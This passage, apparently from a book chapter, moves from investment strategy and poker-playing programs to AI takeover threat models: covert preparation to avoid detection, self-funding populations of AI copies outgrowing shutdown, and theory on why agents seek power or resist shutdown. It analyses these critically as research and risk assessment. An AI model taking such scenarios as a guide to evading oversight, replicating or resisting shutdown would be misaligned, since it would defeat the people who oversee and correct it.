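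It is also unclear what the control score measures. Wiltbank and colleagues expected control-minded investors to lose less partly because they would stake less on each company, but these investors did not stake less. The exits in the study came before the survey, so investors who had already done well may have come to believe they could shape events. In the experiment in *Prediction- and Control-Based Strategies in Entrepreneurship*, people who used control methods were more willing than those who used prediction to accept an uncertain bet after a good outcome, and less willing after a bad one. If angels behave the same way, some may have fewer losses because they stop investing after the first few, even if they have no special ability to steer a company.

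Survivorship bias also remains, because people who lost their money and gave up angel investing were unlikely to be on the groups' mailing lists. The study is a useful first test and modestly supports the claim about failures, but it provides no good evidence that control leads to the largest successes.

### The price of waiting

Uncommitted resources usually earn less than committed ones. Suppose one investor puts $100 into a business that grows by 8 per cent a year, while another puts in $50 and keeps $50 in cash at 2 per cent. After ten years the first has $216 and the second $169. To catch up, the second must find an opportunity that immediately raises the value of the cash by 77 per cent. If someone else has an even chance of taking the opportunity first, it must offer a gain of 154 per cent for the second investor to match the first on average. After twenty years, even an opportunity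 that no one else could take first would have to more than triple the cash.

Cosimo escaped much of this cost because war made cash scarce. He could lend to the city at high rates while other families struggled to pay their taxes. Tax officials also found land easier to trace than money. In a long peace, families with more land and fewer liquid assets might have done better.

Delay can also let a rival close off the opportunity. Wiltbank and colleagues point out that an investor who correctly predicts a growing market can hire the best staff, rent the best sites and sign up customers before anyone else sees their value. An investor who commits only what seems affordable may be too small to compete when competing suddenly requires a lot of money. In the earlier example of three plans, holding cash and buying late had a lower maximum regret than the robust plan C only if the premium for buying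 late was below 4. Once rivals own everything the winning plan requires, they can charge a higher premium or refuse to sell.

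## Poker programs: winning without a model of the opponent

Cosimo de' Medici's strategy relied on what he knew about his rivals, such as the old families' refusal to marry new men. But in some games, a player can secure a minimum average result without knowing anything about the opponent's habits. Researchers have used this fact to build programs that beat leading professionals at poker.

### A game with two coins

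You and an opponent each show heads or tails at the same time. You win $2 if the coins differ, pay $3 if both show heads, and pay $1 if both show tails. The game favours you if you choose at random in the right proportion, even though the four possible results add up to zero.

Suppose you show heads with probability *p*. If the opponent shows heads, you average −3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − 5*p*. If the opponent shows tails, you average 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1. When *p* is 3/8, both averages equal 1/8 of a dollar.

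| How you play | Average against heads | Average against tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always heads | −$3 | $2 |
| Always tails | $2 | −$1 |
| Heads half the time | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| Heads 3/8 of the time | $0.125 | $0.125 |

If you show heads 3/8 of the time, you average 1/8 a round whatever the opponent does, even if they know your method. Any other proportion gives the opponent a reply that leaves you averaging less than 1/8. The opponent can do the same calculation and stop you from averaging more than 1/8 by also showing heads 3/8 of the time.

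In 1928, John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which covers every two-player game with a finite number of strategies in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In any such game, the highest average payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the other can hold them. This amount is called the value of the game. A strategy that guarantees it is called an equilibrium strategy because, if both players use one, neither can gain by changing alone.

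The guarantee limits how much you can win from a predictable opponent. Against someone who always shows heads, always showing tails would earn you $2 a round, which is $1.875 more than the 3/8 method earns on average. Game theorists call departing from equilibrium to profit from an opponent's habits exploitative play. It requires a forecast, since always showing tails beats the 3/8 method only if the opponent shows heads more than 3/8 of the time. If the opponent notices and switches to tails, you lose $1 a round.

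The guarantee also applies only to the average result. Against someone who always shows heads, a player using the 3/8 method will still be behind about a quarter of the time after 100 rounds, and about 5 per cent of the time after 1,000.

### Libratus, 2017

In Texas hold'em, each player has two hidden cards, and five shared cards appear in stages between four rounds of betting. Brown and Sandholm (2017) describe Libratus, a program for the two-player version in which players may bet as much as they have. That game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so no computer can work through them all.

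Libratus therefore began with a simplified game that treated similar bets and similar hands as the same. A bet of $101, for example, calls for nearly the same reply as one of $100. The program played this smaller game against itself, starting with random play. After each simulated hand, it calculated how much more or less the other actions would have earned, and added this to a running total for each action, called its regret. It then chose actions with more regret more often.

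The coin game shows why this process approaches an equilibrium. When the opponent shows heads, you would have earned $5 more with tails than with heads, and when the opponent shows tails, you would have earned $3 more with heads. These gains balance when the opponent shows heads three times in eight. The opponent has the opposite incentives, so both players' average behaviour moves towards showing heads 3/8 of the time.

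The result was what Brown and Sandholm call a blueprint, detailed for the early rounds of betting and rough for the later ones. When a hand reached the third round, Libratus computed a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand. It mostly looked for a refinement that left the opponent no better off than under the blueprint, whatever cards they held. A simpler method is to assume that the opponent is also following the blueprint, but this is less safe because an opponent can exploit the assumption by playing differently.

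Brown and Sandholm tested both methods on small versions of poker, where they could calculate how much a perfect opponent would win. The safer method cut that amount by more than a factor of four in every game. The simpler method did even better in one game, but in another it made the program nearly ten times as exploitable as it was with no refinement. Libratus nevertheless used the simpler method once per hand, when it first reached the third round, because that method often works well in practice, so Libratus didn't have a complete guarantee in the match.

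Each night, Libratus also repaired its blueprint. It found bet sizes that its opponents had often used in the first betting round and that were far from any it had prepared for, then computed replies to them. Most of these repairs did not depend on how a particular person played, so they would also work against anyone else. Brown and Sandholm largely avoided having the program exploit its opponents' weaknesses, because that would have left it open to exploitation in return.

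In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. It beat each of them and won an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. A big blind is a compulsory opening bet and the usual unit for measuring results. If the hands were independent, luck alone would produce such a result about once in 5,000 matches. They weren't quite independent, because the program and the humans both changed their play during the match, but the margin is large enough that this hardly matters.

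The match is strong evidence that Libratus was better than these four professionals, but weaker evidence that nobody could have beaten it, because a perfect opponent might have found weaknesses that the four missed.

The refinement during play seems to have been essential. The blueprint on its own lost to the strongest earlier poker program, though by too little to rule out chance. The full Libratus beat that program by 6.3 big blinds per 100 hands.

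### Pluribus, 2019

Most people play poker at tables with more than two players, where playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees anything useful. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be far from everyone else. With three players, any even spacing is an equilibrium, such as 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, 1, 5 and 9, or 2, 6 and 10. If each player computes a different equilibrium and picks a spot from it, they could end up crowded together at 12, 1 and 2, even though everyone calculated correctly. This can't happen in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because any equilibrium strategy works against any other.

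Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up on a theoretical goal and tried to build a program that would beat strong humans in practice. Pluribus also computed a blueprint by playing against itself, in eight days on a single server that they estimate would have cost about $144 to rent. During a hand, Pluribus searched a limited distance ahead and allowed for each player to continue in any of four ways: following the blueprint, or leaning towards folding, calling or raising. A plan that worked against only one of these would do badly when the others switched, so the search favoured balanced play. Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents' habits.

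In one experiment, the program played against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Over 10,000 hands in 12 days, it won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, after a statistical correction that removed some of the luck. The standard error was 2.5, so the 95 per cent range for its true advantage is roughly zero to 9.7. A program with no advantage would do this well about 3 per cent of the time.

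In another experiment, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of the program. Elias held the record for World Poker Tour titles, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Together they lost 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5. Elias's loss was statistically significant on its own, but Ferguson's was not.

These results make it likely that Pluribus was the better player, but this is much less certain than it was for Libratus. The results also come from games against opponents who were playing for themselves. The organisers did not tell the professionals who else was at the table, which made it harder to team up against the program, and the copies of Pluribus could not collude.

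### Stratego and other games since

Poker involves relatively little hidden information. A Texas hold'em player has only 1,326 possible pairs of hidden cards, while Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements. Google DeepMind's program DeepNash reached the top three on an online Stratego site in 2022, but the best humans remained ahead.

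In late 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reported the first program that clearly surpassed them, Ataraxos. It won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. The match took place in July 2025 and the paper appeared in *Nature* on 1 October 2026, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, while training DeepNash would cost an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million at current prices, according to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026).

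Ataraxos estimates what its opponent's hidden pieces are without studying that opponent. It learned to do this by playing itself, so its estimates describe what a player like Ataraxos would have in that position. It then samples possible arrangements of the pieces, simulates play after each candidate move, and picks a move at random, favouring those that did well. If its training reduced randomness too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

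The match was a good test of whether such a program needs to adapt, because Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adjust to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. He did not find enough to win, although twenty games are too few to show that none exist. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against various players.

Zhang and Sandholm (2025) report that their program beat the world's best players at another game, a form of chess in which each side sees only part of the board (*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*). Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report the same result for an online war game (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*). Their program played on the public ladder for two months without being changed, finished first in all ten weekly rankings, and won 189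 of 256 games against the player the community considers the best ever.

Despite this record, programs trained against themselves can still be exploitable. Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat the programs that had defeated top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. They suggest this may be because the training methods did not ensure an equilibrium. Long matches and public play are therefore more convincing than a few surprising victories.

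### An open method and a hidden hand

You could explain the 3/8 method to your opponent in the coin game and still average 12.5 cents a round. But if the opponent could see your coin before choosing theirs, they would match it every time. You would pay $3 on three rounds in eight and $1 on the other five, an average loss of $1.75 a round.

Suppose there is $100 in a poker pot, no more cards are to come, and you have either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. You bet $100, so your opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200. If exactly a third of your bets are bluffs, calling breaks even on average. Your opponent gains nothing from knowing this proportion unless they can tell which bets are bluffs. To avoid revealing that, the poker program Pluribus calculated what it would do with every hand it might hold before acting on the hand it had.

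A robust strategy in such games therefore does not need a secret method. Opponents of the Generals.io program could see the total size of its army and territory on a public scoreboard, but not where its forces were. Similarly, a country with missile submarines can announce the fleet while concealing its position.

Real programs only approximate an equilibrium, so publishing a program could help an opponent find where the approximation is poor. Brown and Sandholm published an outline of the main algorithms in Pluribus but not the code, because they judged the risk too great in a game people play for money. Straka and colleagues released their training code and the recordings of every game.

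### When opponents combine, leave or change the rules

Opponents can see who is winning even when the cards are hidden. In the coin game, a sensible opponent would notice that they lose an eighth of a dollar a round on average and stop playing. You would then earn nothing, because the theorem guarantees a result only for rounds that are played. The match organisers dealt with this by paying the human players. Each of Libratus's opponents was guaranteed $20,000, and Niemeijer received $1,000 plus a bonus for every win or draw.

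A coalition can turn a fair game into a losing one for the player left out. Suppose three people each show one side of a coin, and the odd one out pays $1 to each of the others. If all three match, nobody pays. When everyone picks heads or tails with equal probability, all three break even on average, and none can do better by changing strategy alone. Now suppose two of them secretly toss a coin before each round and both show the result. The third player will match them half the time and pay $2 the other half, whichever side he or she shows, and so loses an average of $1 a round.

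The third player can treat the pair as a single opponent, and the minimax theorem then applies again, but it guarantees only that the average loss will be at most $1. Brown and Sandholm note that the two-player format used for Libratus prevented collusion between opponents. When other players can form an alliance, the result depends on who joins it, and predicting that is the kind of forecasting an equilibrium strategy was supposed to avoid.

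Fixed teams are less of a problem. Ataraxos's designers used the same methods to beat earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which the rules pair two players against the third. Games in which players choose their allies as they go are harder. Straka and colleagues tested only one-on-one play in Generals.io and left its team and free-for-all versions to future work. In Diplomacy, a game of shifting alliances, Meta's program Cicero reached the top tenth of an online league but did not clearly surpass the best humans, according to Clubic.

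The players' interests may also overlap, and then it is wasteful to play as if the other side wants you to lose. For example, two companies could each earn $5 million from a joint project, but if only one invests, it loses $1 million. A company that wants the best guaranteed result stays out and is sure of zero. If both stay out, each misses the $5 million it could have earned.

Opponents with enough power can also change the rules. Suppose the amount you pay when both coins show heads rises from $3 to $5. If you keep showing heads 3/8 of the time, an opponent who always shows heads wins an average of 62.5 cents a round from you. At the new equilibrium, you show heads 30 per cent of the time and still lose an average of 10 cents a round. The Florentine oligarchs changed the rules when they exiled Cosimo instead of continuing to compete with him for offices.

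Libratus could handle an unexpected bet because the rules of poker define every legal bet, even those missing from its blueprint. In tests on small games, computing a fresh reply to such a bet made the program more than ten times less exploitable than rounding the bet to the nearest familiar size. Outside a game, no rulebook lists what an opponent may do, and a planner can't compute a reply to a move it hasn't thought of. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems that can be simulated quickly and accurately. A war or political power struggle falls outside that limit if the rivals can invent weapons, change laws or recruit outsiders. Sandholm has nonetheless founded companies that might offer this technology to business and military clients, according to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*.

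### A draw is not dominance

Even when every condition holds, the guarantee can be modest. The other player in the coin game can guarantee nothing better than an average loss of 12.5 cents a round. If the players swap roles after every round, the advantage cancels out and each can guarantee only to break even on average. Two equally good equilibrium players, such as an attacking AI and defenders who have copied its strategy, would also break even on average in a fair game.

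Libratus won by a wide margin because its opponents made mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option a third of the time breaks even against everybody, however badly they play. In poker, though, errors such as folding too many good hands lose money against an equilibrium strategy, and the game is so complicated that just breaking even against one is hard. A program can profit from such errors without predicting which ones a person will make. But it relies on people continuing to make them, and professionals can study its play and improve.

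A cautious strategy can also lose to rivals at other tables. Suppose two people each play 100 rounds of the coin game against someone who always shows heads, and whoever wins more takes control of the casino. The equilibrium player will win about $12.50, while the other player, who guessed the habit and always showed tails, will win $200.

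## An AI that gathers copies, money and options: the scenarios and the theory

A poker program can't earn more chips between hands or make a thousand copies of itself to play at other tables, but an AI that sought power in the wider world might be able to do the equivalent of both. People who worry about this have described two main ways AI could defeat humanity. In one, a single AI wins because it is far cleverer than its opponents. In the other, AIs win because there are so many of them and they own so much, which is closer to a strategy that needs little prediction.

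### Cleverness and numbers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a very clever AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, summarizes what Bostrom's AI could do. It could design better versions of itself, break into software around the world, manipulate people, make a fortune quickly, and develop cheap weapons strong enough to defeat human armies. It would also plan better than any human and would never attempt a takeover that people might detect and stop, so it would have to prepare in secret and act openly only when it expected to win.

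Such an AI would have to predict what people will notice, though it would not need to know beforehand which line of research will produce the decisive weapon. Suppose its preparations involve 20 steps, each with a 3 per cent chance of arousing serious suspicion. If the chances are independent, it completes all 20 unnoticed only about 54 per cent of the time. To raise that to 90 per cent, it must reduce the risk at each step to about half a per cent. Predicting what people will notice means making short-range forecasts about people the AI can observe, so Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-range strategy apply only weakly. They apply more strongly to the open attack, which the AI can't rehearse in public. Secrecy also slows the AI down, because it has to avoid anything that looks suspicious, and another AI may overtake it while it waits.

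Karnofsky thinks that AIs could defeat humanity even if they were no cleverer than people. He imagines a system that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training it takes far more computing than running it, and he assumes 10³⁰ calculations for training and 10¹⁴ a second for running one copy. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computing to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

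The inputs are very uncertain. Karnofsky took them from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and his running cost is a tenth of the report's central estimate. Changing only that number would reduce the population to about 30 million skilled workers, still many times the workforce of any company. He says that using all of the report's central estimates would strengthen his case, though the AI would arrive later. A more serious limitation is that the calculation describes what the developer could run, while an AI working against its developer would have to gain control of that hardware or pay for its own.

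Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of multiplying AIs, because it is profitable. In his scenario, the AIs mostly behave well while businesses and armies give them more to do. Eventually they need what he calls a headquarters, a property where they can run servers and factories without humans shutting them down. Human allies might officially own it. From there the AIs could earn money, buy more computing power and build up military strength. They could decide late whether to win with large numbers of robots, a new weapon or control of other people's computers. Each step has an ordinary commercial reason, as Cosimo de' Medici's loans to Florence did.

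| | Bostrom's scenario | Karnofsky's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI must predict | What people will notice, and whether its weapons will work at the first attempt | That people will keep paying for AI labour, and that other AIs will join in |
| What it can leave open | Which line of research will succeed | When to act, with which weapons, and how to earn the money |
| Where it is slow | Research and construction in secret | Acquiring property, factories and computing power |
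| Where it is visible | Any mistake during preparation, then the attack itself | Growth in numbers and wealth from the start, though the purpose may be unclear |

Karnofsky asks readers to assume that AIs would want to overthrow humanity and would cooperate with each other. He does not argue in this essay that they would want to. His reply to people who expect a balance of power depends heavily on this assumption. Many companies and governments will have AI, but if all the AIs are on the same side, it doesn't matter who owns them. The reply is correct under that assumption, but if 200 million of the 300 million AIs sided with humans, the rebels would be outnumbered two to one, even without counting the humans.

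Copies of one system may well take the same side because they have the same training. Their shared training makes cooperation easier, but it also means they can all fail for the same reason. If investigators find a test that gets one copy to reveal the plan, it will probably work on the others.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs, such as AIs caught stealing or lying, but doubts that people would respond in time. He compares the situation to a civil war or revolution, in which people avoid hopeless attacks and then rise up quickly when they see a chance of winning. The comparison shows that a warning may not be enough, but not that warnings usually fail, since governments have also suppressed many revolts after noticing early signs.

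Restricting AI to a small part of the world's computers would not necessarily remove the danger. Karnofsky points out that this would leave a great deal of spare computing power, with few other AIs competing for it, so a single AI that got free could easily multiply. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The number of AIs in official use would then be a poor guide to how many there might soon be.

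*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a similar pair of threats. AIs might persuade people that they are safe to deploy widely and then use their positions to take power, or human control might erode gradually as millions or billions of copies spread through society. The paper says it is very hard to predict how superhuman AIs would pursue power, but still calls deploying power-seeking AIs an unacceptable risk. People can reasonably take precautions without knowing how an attack would happen, as the RAND analysts did with Soviet bombers.

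### What a population of copies could earn

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has studied whether they could support themselves. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) tests abilities, including making money, that are relevant to what it calls autonomous replication and adaptation. A system can reach the threshold for this without being able to escape from its developer, since it might obtain the files needed to run it in some other way.

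According to the paper, the risks become much harder to limit once large numbers of copies are outside human control. Over several years, thousands or millions of copies could spend their income on more copies, faster computing, or training more capable successors. Even a simple harm could become serious if enough copies took part.

The growth rate of such a population would depend on its profit margin and the share of copies it loses. Suppose a copy costs $10,000 a year to run, paid in advance, and the population spends everything it earns on running more copies. At the end of each year, people find and shut down some of the copies.

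| Each copy's yearly earnings | Share shut down each year | Yearly growth factor | Time to grow from 1,000 copies to a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | None | 4 | 5 years |
| $15,000 | None | 1.5 | 17 years |
| $15,000 | A quarter | 1.125 | 59 years |
| $15,000 | A third | 1 | Never |
| $10,500 | None | 1.05 | 142 years |

Defenders can stop the growth without finding every copy. If each copy earns 1.5 times what it costs, shutting down a third of them each year is enough. If each earns four times what it costs, defenders would have to shut down three-quarters each year.

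Competition could also reduce the margin. If customers can legally hire the same AI from its developer, they won't pay much more for its work than it costs to run. The last row shows this case. The population would grow much faster if it had abilities that nobody else was selling. Crime might pay better than honest work, but victims complain and police investigate, so more copies would be shut down.

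The table assumes that customers and hardware never run out. A million copies earning $15,000 a year each would take in $15 billion a year, as much as a very large company. The AIs would not need to predict which customers would hire them, but they would need people to keep accepting their work and renting them computers. They could lose much of their income at once if the main providers of computing power checked customers more carefully.

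### Why options help with many goals

Both scenarios assume that an AI has reason to gather resources. The usual argument for this is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. In 2012 Bostrom defined such means as useful "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Usefulness across goals and usefulness across situations need different evidence, because a resource that helps with most goals in today's world might stop helping if the world changes.

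In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a result about the range of possible goals. In a simple example, an agent stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to room A, and the right door leads to a corridor from which the agent can enter room B, C or D. Once it enters a room, it stays there forever. The four rooms are worth 10, 6, 3 and 0 to the agent, but an observer doesn't know which room has which value.

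There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four rooms. Room A has the highest value in six of them, so the agent should go left. In the other 18 it should go right. If room A stands for being switched off, the agent avoids it in three-quarters of the cases. It doesn't need a fear of death or a love of power to do this, because the room with the highest value is more likely to be on the side with more rooms.

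Turner and colleagues generalize this. If one action offers a copy of everything that another offers, and perhaps more, then under certain conditions it is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the agent's values as the other action. They define a position's power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there on average across different goals. If each room's value is a random number between 0 and 1, the left door offers an average of 1/2, while the right door offers 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

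The agent also has to value later rewards. One that considered only its next step would be as likely to prefer the left door as the right, since each leads to just one place. The results about shutdown apply to agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, where a player who dies sees one final screen but a player who survives can reach thousands of other positions. If an agent could end up in any of 1,000 states, one of which was shutdown, shutdown would rank first in one in 1,000 of the possible orders of preference.

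### Many goals or many futures

The theorem averages over the goals an agent might have, not over possible futures. In the example, the agent knows where both doors lead, and nobody can lock them. An agent that wants room B goes right because B is there, and has no use for C or D. The uncertainty belongs to an observer who doesn't know what the agent wants. The model can include chance events, but an agent following the best strategy acts as if it knew their probabilities.

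The managers of the Colorado River face a different question, because they know fairly well what they want but don't know how much water will come. To see whether options help someone in that position, we have to keep the goal fixed and vary the future. Suppose an agent has one destination and two doors to choose from. The left door leads to a single route, which is open 60 per cent of the time. The right door leads to three routes, and the agent can use any that is open. If each of the three is independently open 30 per cent of the time, at least one is open about 66 per cent of the time, so the agent should choose the right door. If each is open only 25 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 58 per cent, and the left door is better. The agent can choose well without predicting which routes will be open, but it needs to know roughly how reliable each one is.

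Turner and colleagues note that their theorems apply only to agents that always choose the best available strategy in an environment with a finite number of states, all of which they can observe. Real systems that learn from experience rarely find the best strategy in a complicated environment. They still expect the main conclusions to generalize, and conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. This conjecture goes beyond their theorems, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes it away from others.

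Keeping options open can even make an agent more careful. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Leaving the vase intact preserves more options, because the robot could still break it later but could never put it back together. An AI might likewise have a reason not to destroy a civilisation whose members it could trade with or learn from. The strength of that reason depends on what the AI wants and whether people are likely to get in its way.

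### Owning things and having a plan that works

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, argue that "power" has several meanings in this debate. One is control over resources that matter to humanity, including control over what other people do. A president or the head of a large company has a lot of it. Another, which they call goal robust power, is being well placed to achieve a particular goal however events turn out. If two people take a bus to the airport and it breaks down, the one with money for a taxi has more of this power because they can change their plan.

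They distinguish both from the ability to achieve many different goals, which is close to what Turner and colleagues measure. This last notion depends on the observer's uncertainty about what the agent wants. Being president, for example, helps with some goals but would get in the way of someone who wants to play professional baseball or live privately.

Levinstein and Rushing expect an AI with a distant goal to seek robustness, because it can't foresee everything that might go wrong. But they don't think it would necessarily seek control over humanity's resources. A great mathematician would cross the street for $10 million, but might not give up years of mathematics to earn it. Similarly, an AI that wants to calculate the digits of π might help maintain an economy that produces computer chips instead of seizing the factories. Whether it seeks control depends on its goal and its other abilities.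 They conclude that we should not be confident either way, and put the chance that an advanced AI will pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at about 25 per cent.

A simple calculation about redundancy supports their distinction when the goal is limited. Suppose an AI needs one working computer centre, and each centre independently fails one time in ten. Its chance of success is 90 per cent with one centre, 99 with two, 99.9 with three and 99.99 with four. If acquiring each extra centre carries a one-in-1,000 risk of provoking people to shut everything down, the AI should stop at three, because a fourth would reduce the chance of failure by slightly less than that.

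This reasoning is weaker for an AI that always wants more, such as one that values every additional digit of π. It also fails when people are the main threat to the plan. A decision by governments to shut down every centre would be a common-cause failure, and the most robust plan might then be to make governments unable to take that decision. Levinstein and Rushing acknowledge that an AI might choose takeover if it saw humans, or another AI they might build, as a threat to its survival, or if it needed large amounts of a raw material that humans also need.

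One of their examples is less reassuring than they intend. They suggest that an AI calculating π might fill the galaxy with hardy microorganisms that do the calculation, because this would be more robust than turning everything into computers. Such an AI would not be trying to rule people, but it could still use an enormous amount of material without asking anyone. An AI that relied on the human economy for its chips would depend on people to keep supplying them, and a cautious planner might want to protect that supply by force.

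### When nobody can say which choice gives more power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of results, including results that depend partly on chance. He assumes an agent's goals are random, meaning an observer has no reason to expect it to prefer any particular outcome. If one position lets the agent do everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose that position than the other. If the position expands what the agent can do in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even accept a small risk to reach it.

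This supports some familiar claims. An agent that survives can usually produce much the same effects as its death by doing nothing, and it normally has many other options too. Free information can't reduce an agent's choices, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money and computing power may expand what an agent can do in every direction, though Tarsney says this takes a good deal of idealization.

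But most real choices involve a trade-off, and Tarsney proves that the options can't all be ranked by power in a way that predicts what an agent with random goals will prefer. His proof works for three or more outcomes. With four, for example, an agent might choose between a shield, which lets it rule out any one outcome it chooses and makes the other three equally likely, and a lever, which lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each.

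| Agent | Chance of a good outcome with the shield | Chance with the lever |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are good and one is bad | 100% | 83% |
| One outcome is good and three are bad | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please should choose the shield, and one that is hard to please should choose the lever. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent it is can't say which choice gives it more power, if "power" is supposed to predict the agent's behaviour.

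An AI might face a similar choice between growing rich in public and staying small and hidden. Wealth would give it more ways to bring about the outcome it most wants, but secrecy might protect it from the one it most wants to avoid. The claim that all agents want power isn't enough to predict whether the AI would act openly or hide.

Tarsney finds that the prediction becomes stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty, because such power makes almost every goal easier to achieve. Suppose an agent rates outcomes from 0 to 1 and expects an outcome worth 0.3 if it obeys its owners. Taking control would be worth almost 1 and a failed attempt 0, so it should try if its chance of success is above about 30 per cent. If obedience were worth 0.9, it would need a chance above about 90 per cent.

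This covers the decisive strategic advantage that worries people most, but it doesn't explain how an AI would get close to one. Tarsney thinks the argument may predict relatively little in a world with many strong actors, where nobody can expect anything like absolute power and trying to get it is dangerous. An AI in that world might still gather copies and money, but we would need to know something about its goals to be confident that it would. He also notes that agents don't always compete for power. If a group of friends are ordering pizza and each would give in to anyone else's suggestion, they all have the power to choose the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power does limit another's.

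### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), Thorstad argues that even a proof that power is useful would not show that AIs will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To support fears of catastrophe, one has to show that AIs would want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it.

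Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals. For example, one AI was trained to open chests with keys, but in places with many keys it collected them and ignored the chests. But he doubts such mistakes will grow into a willingness to disempower humanity, particularly in language models, which understand a great deal about human morality. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

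That answer is good evidence that the model understood the moral problem, but much weaker evidence of what an AI would do during a long task with access to money and computers. An agent can know that something is wrong and do it anyway, and Thorstad himself says that an AI with harmful aims would have no reason to announce them.

His objections to Turner and colleagues are stronger. He argues that their work shows at most that an AI would resist being switched off, which is far from showing that it would seek control over humanity. Resisting shutdown could lead to seeking control if the AI could keep itself running only by disempowering people, but that needs a separate argument.

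Thorstad also shows that redescribing the choices can easily change the result. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the AI can never leave, where it can do things like count sheep. In the example with two doors, the left door would now lead to, say, ten such rooms instead of room A, while the right door would still lead to three rooms. If all orders of preference count equally, the agent's favourite is now on the left in 10 cases out of 13, or about 77 per cent, up from 25. If this reasoning worked, people could make AIs safe by offering them plenty of harmless rooms. But an intelligent agent might regard the ten rooms as much the same, in which case counting rooms is not a good guide to its behaviour. Success rates on the Colorado River had the same weakness, since they changed when analysts added more dry futures.

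Finally, Thorstad objects to treating every rearrangement of an agent's values as something that might easily have happened. He would, for example, help an old lady cross the street and would not rob her. We can describe a version of him with those values reversed, but that doesn't mean he nearly turned out that way. Listing more crimes he could commit against her doesn't make him more likely to commit one either. Training similarly selects some values over others, so we can't work out how likely an AI is to seek power by counting rearrangements and ignoring training.

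This is a good reply to anyone who treats Turner and colleagues' result as a probability. But their paper already says that designers usually try to specify good goals and that this may be hard to do. The remaining disagreement is about how reliably training produces the intended values, and neither counting permutations nor questioning a chatbot can settle it. Thorstad shows that the leading arguments fall short of their conclusion, but not that AIs won't seek power. A single sufficiently capable AI that did seek power would be enough to make Karnofsky's scenario relevant.

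### Whether humans can copy the strategy

Even an AI that pursues money, allies and computing power will have competitors who want the same things. In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the name "strategy-stealing assumption" to the idea that humans can gather flexible influence as well as an AI can. The name comes from game theory, where one can prove that in some board games the second player has no guaranteed way of winning, because the first player could use it instead. Similarly, if saving, investing and making alliances are good strategies for an AI, people can use them too.

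Suppose an AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If both earn 20 per cent a year and reinvest everything, the AI will still have 1 per cent after a century and be no closer to dominance, however much its holdings have grown. When returns are equal, strategies that need little forecasting work best for those who already own most of the resources, which at present means humans.

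Christiano presented this as an assumption that might fail, and the example shows one way it could. People don't reinvest everything, because they have to eat and want to enjoy their lives. If they spend three-quarters of their returns, their resources grow by 5 per cent a year while the AI's grow by 20 per cent, and the AI will own half of everything after about 34 years. If they spend only half of their returns, this takes about 53 years. People can keep up without predicting anything, but only by giving up a good deal of consumption.

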